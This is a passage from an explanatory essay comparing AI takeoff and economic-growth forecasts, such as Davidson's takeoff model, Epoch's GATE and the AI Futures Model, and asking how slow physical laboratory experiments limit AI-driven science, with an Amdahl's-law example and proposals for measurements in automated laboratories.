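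According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has three production functions similar to Jones's formula, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The model represents physical constraints through the share of tasks that equipment performs. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* sets this share at 50 percent for goods and services, 30 percent for hardware research and zero for software research. The 50 percent figure is a rough estimate based on labour's share of world income.

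Davidson finds that, with equipment and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour could only about quadruple the world's output. If equipment's share is 50 percent, this corresponds to a substitution parameter θ of −0.5. If the same θ applied to hardware research, where equipment's share is 30 percent, research output could rise at most 11-fold. There would be no ceiling if equipment's share were zero.

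The only research the model includes is on AI hardware and software, so its three-year figure doesn't indicate when new medicines or materials will arrive. Davidson expected leaving out other research to have a fairly small effect at first, because doubling the inputs to production doubles output at once, while doubling the inputs to research only doubles the rate of progress, which takes years to add up.

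Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar scope. In its model, research improves computer hardware and software, and better AI then automates work across the economy. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion of computing power or other capital more expensive. These costs would apply to new laboratories, but the model does not treat laboratories as a separate category.

*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) introduces the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. The model explicitly includes the number of experiments that AI researchers can run, which depends on computing power as well as labour. Researchers with better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments, get more out of each one. The model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later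 than its predecessor did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Most of the paper's simulations give 300 to 3,000 times as much AI research output by 2035. A chemist who applied that figure to catalyst research would be assuming that experiments in furnaces can keep pace with experiments on computers.

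Results from these models bear on science indirectly, by suggesting how fast cognitive labour, the C in Forethought's formula, might grow, but they contain almost no information about P.

### A growth estimate and a survey

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is more cautious, estimating that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks. The estimate comes from a model of cognitive work whose inputs are the number of tasks AI can automate, how well those tasks can replace others, the cost of AI and how automation is spread across industries.

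Inference Magazine discusses research on chips, robotics and medicine separately, and concludes that the number of experiments will most likely determine the pace of progress. But the speed of an experiment is not one of the model's listed inputs. A rough figure exists for AI research, where a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme perhaps five times faster. A similar guess from chemists or biologists about ten times as many laboratory benches would be very useful.

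Expert opinion is older and less specific. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after machines reach human level. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within 30 years, the same as in earlier rounds of the survey. The gap between the two figures could reflect slow experiments, but it could also reflect slow construction, regulation or adoption. The respondents were experts on AI, and probably few of them had much experience with slow experiments such as studies of aging in mice.

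### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Kind of experiment | What carries the constraint | Where it came from | What a change does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Physical, in biology | Tenfold speed-up instead of a hundredfold | Judgement | 5.5-fold if only half of progress speeds up |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Physical, in all fields | Extra factor of ten; γ = 0.7 | Research spending | γ = 0.35 raises the requirement to 95 million |
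| *Takeoff speeds report* | AI hardware and software | Equipment's share of tasks | Income shares and judgement | At θ = −0.5, raising the share from 30 to 50 percent lowers the ceiling from 11 to 4 |
| *GATE* | AI hardware and software | Adjustment costs on capital | Set by the user if desired | Higher costs slow expansion |
| AI Futures Model | On computers | Computing power for experiments | Estimates for AI research | Less computing power means fewer experiments |
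| Inference Magazine | None in the growth model | How well automated tasks replace others | Economic modelling | Tighter bottlenecks move growth towards 3 points |

### Thinking, bench work and waiting

Suppose that a laboratory project is 30 percent thinking, 50 percent bench work and 20 percent unavoidable waiting, for example while cells grow. If thinking becomes *a* times faster and bench work *b* times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of

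1 / (0.3/a + 0.5/b + 0.2)

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 1.4 |
| Bench work also 10 times faster | 4.0 |
| Bench work 100 times faster instead of 10 | 4.9 |
| Bench work 10 times faster, half as many samples in each round | 4.4 |
| Bench work 10 times faster, half as many rounds | 8.0 |

Once the robots are ten times faster, making them a hundred times faster adds little, because the waiting time in each round remains. Halving the number of rounds doubles the speed of the project because it halves the waiting time too, while halving the samples in each round saves only bench time. A forecaster who knows that an algorithm "needs half as many experiments" therefore still has to find out whether it needs fewer rounds or fewer samples per round.

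### What laboratory measurements could add

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, separates several limits that forecasts usually combine: the routine labour of running a standard experiment hundreds of times, the time natural processes take to produce a result, the cost of building the facility, and the work of proving that something is safe. Automated laboratories have measured some of these separately.

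Their records can help set the shares in the example. In the RoboChem-Flex and Ginkgo campaigns, most of the elapsed time was spent on neither thinking nor chemistry. A forecaster who counted all of that time as unavoidable waiting would greatly underestimate what better organisation could achieve.

A forecast could use effective throughput as the speed of bench work, *b*. If a robot is nominally ten times faster but runs 70 percent of the time and 90 percent of its results are valid, *b* is 6.3 and the project speeds up 3.6 times instead of four. This works only where samples are waiting for the bench. For the number of experiments, the relevant figure is the acceleration factor relative to a good chemist, not the published median of 6.

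Nobody seems to have measured θ for laboratory science. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate even for AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the existing data are too weak and calls for targeted experiments instead. A cloud laboratory could run such an experiment in chemistry by giving several teams the same number of wells a week but very different amounts of AI. If the teams with the most AI did no better than those with a moderate amount, that would suggest a ceiling on what more AI can achieve without more wells, at least for that kind of problem.

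A commenter on the post would rather study which real tasks resist automation. In a laboratory, that might mean counting how often someone has to unclog a tube or prepare a fresh stock solution. These counts would help estimate the automation share.

None of these forecasts appears to use a number from an automated laboratory. This may be partly because most of the measurements are recent and come from single campaigns, which are a poor basis for predicting a whole field. The share of time each task takes would probably be the easiest measurement to collect more widely, since automated laboratories can record when each task starts and ends.
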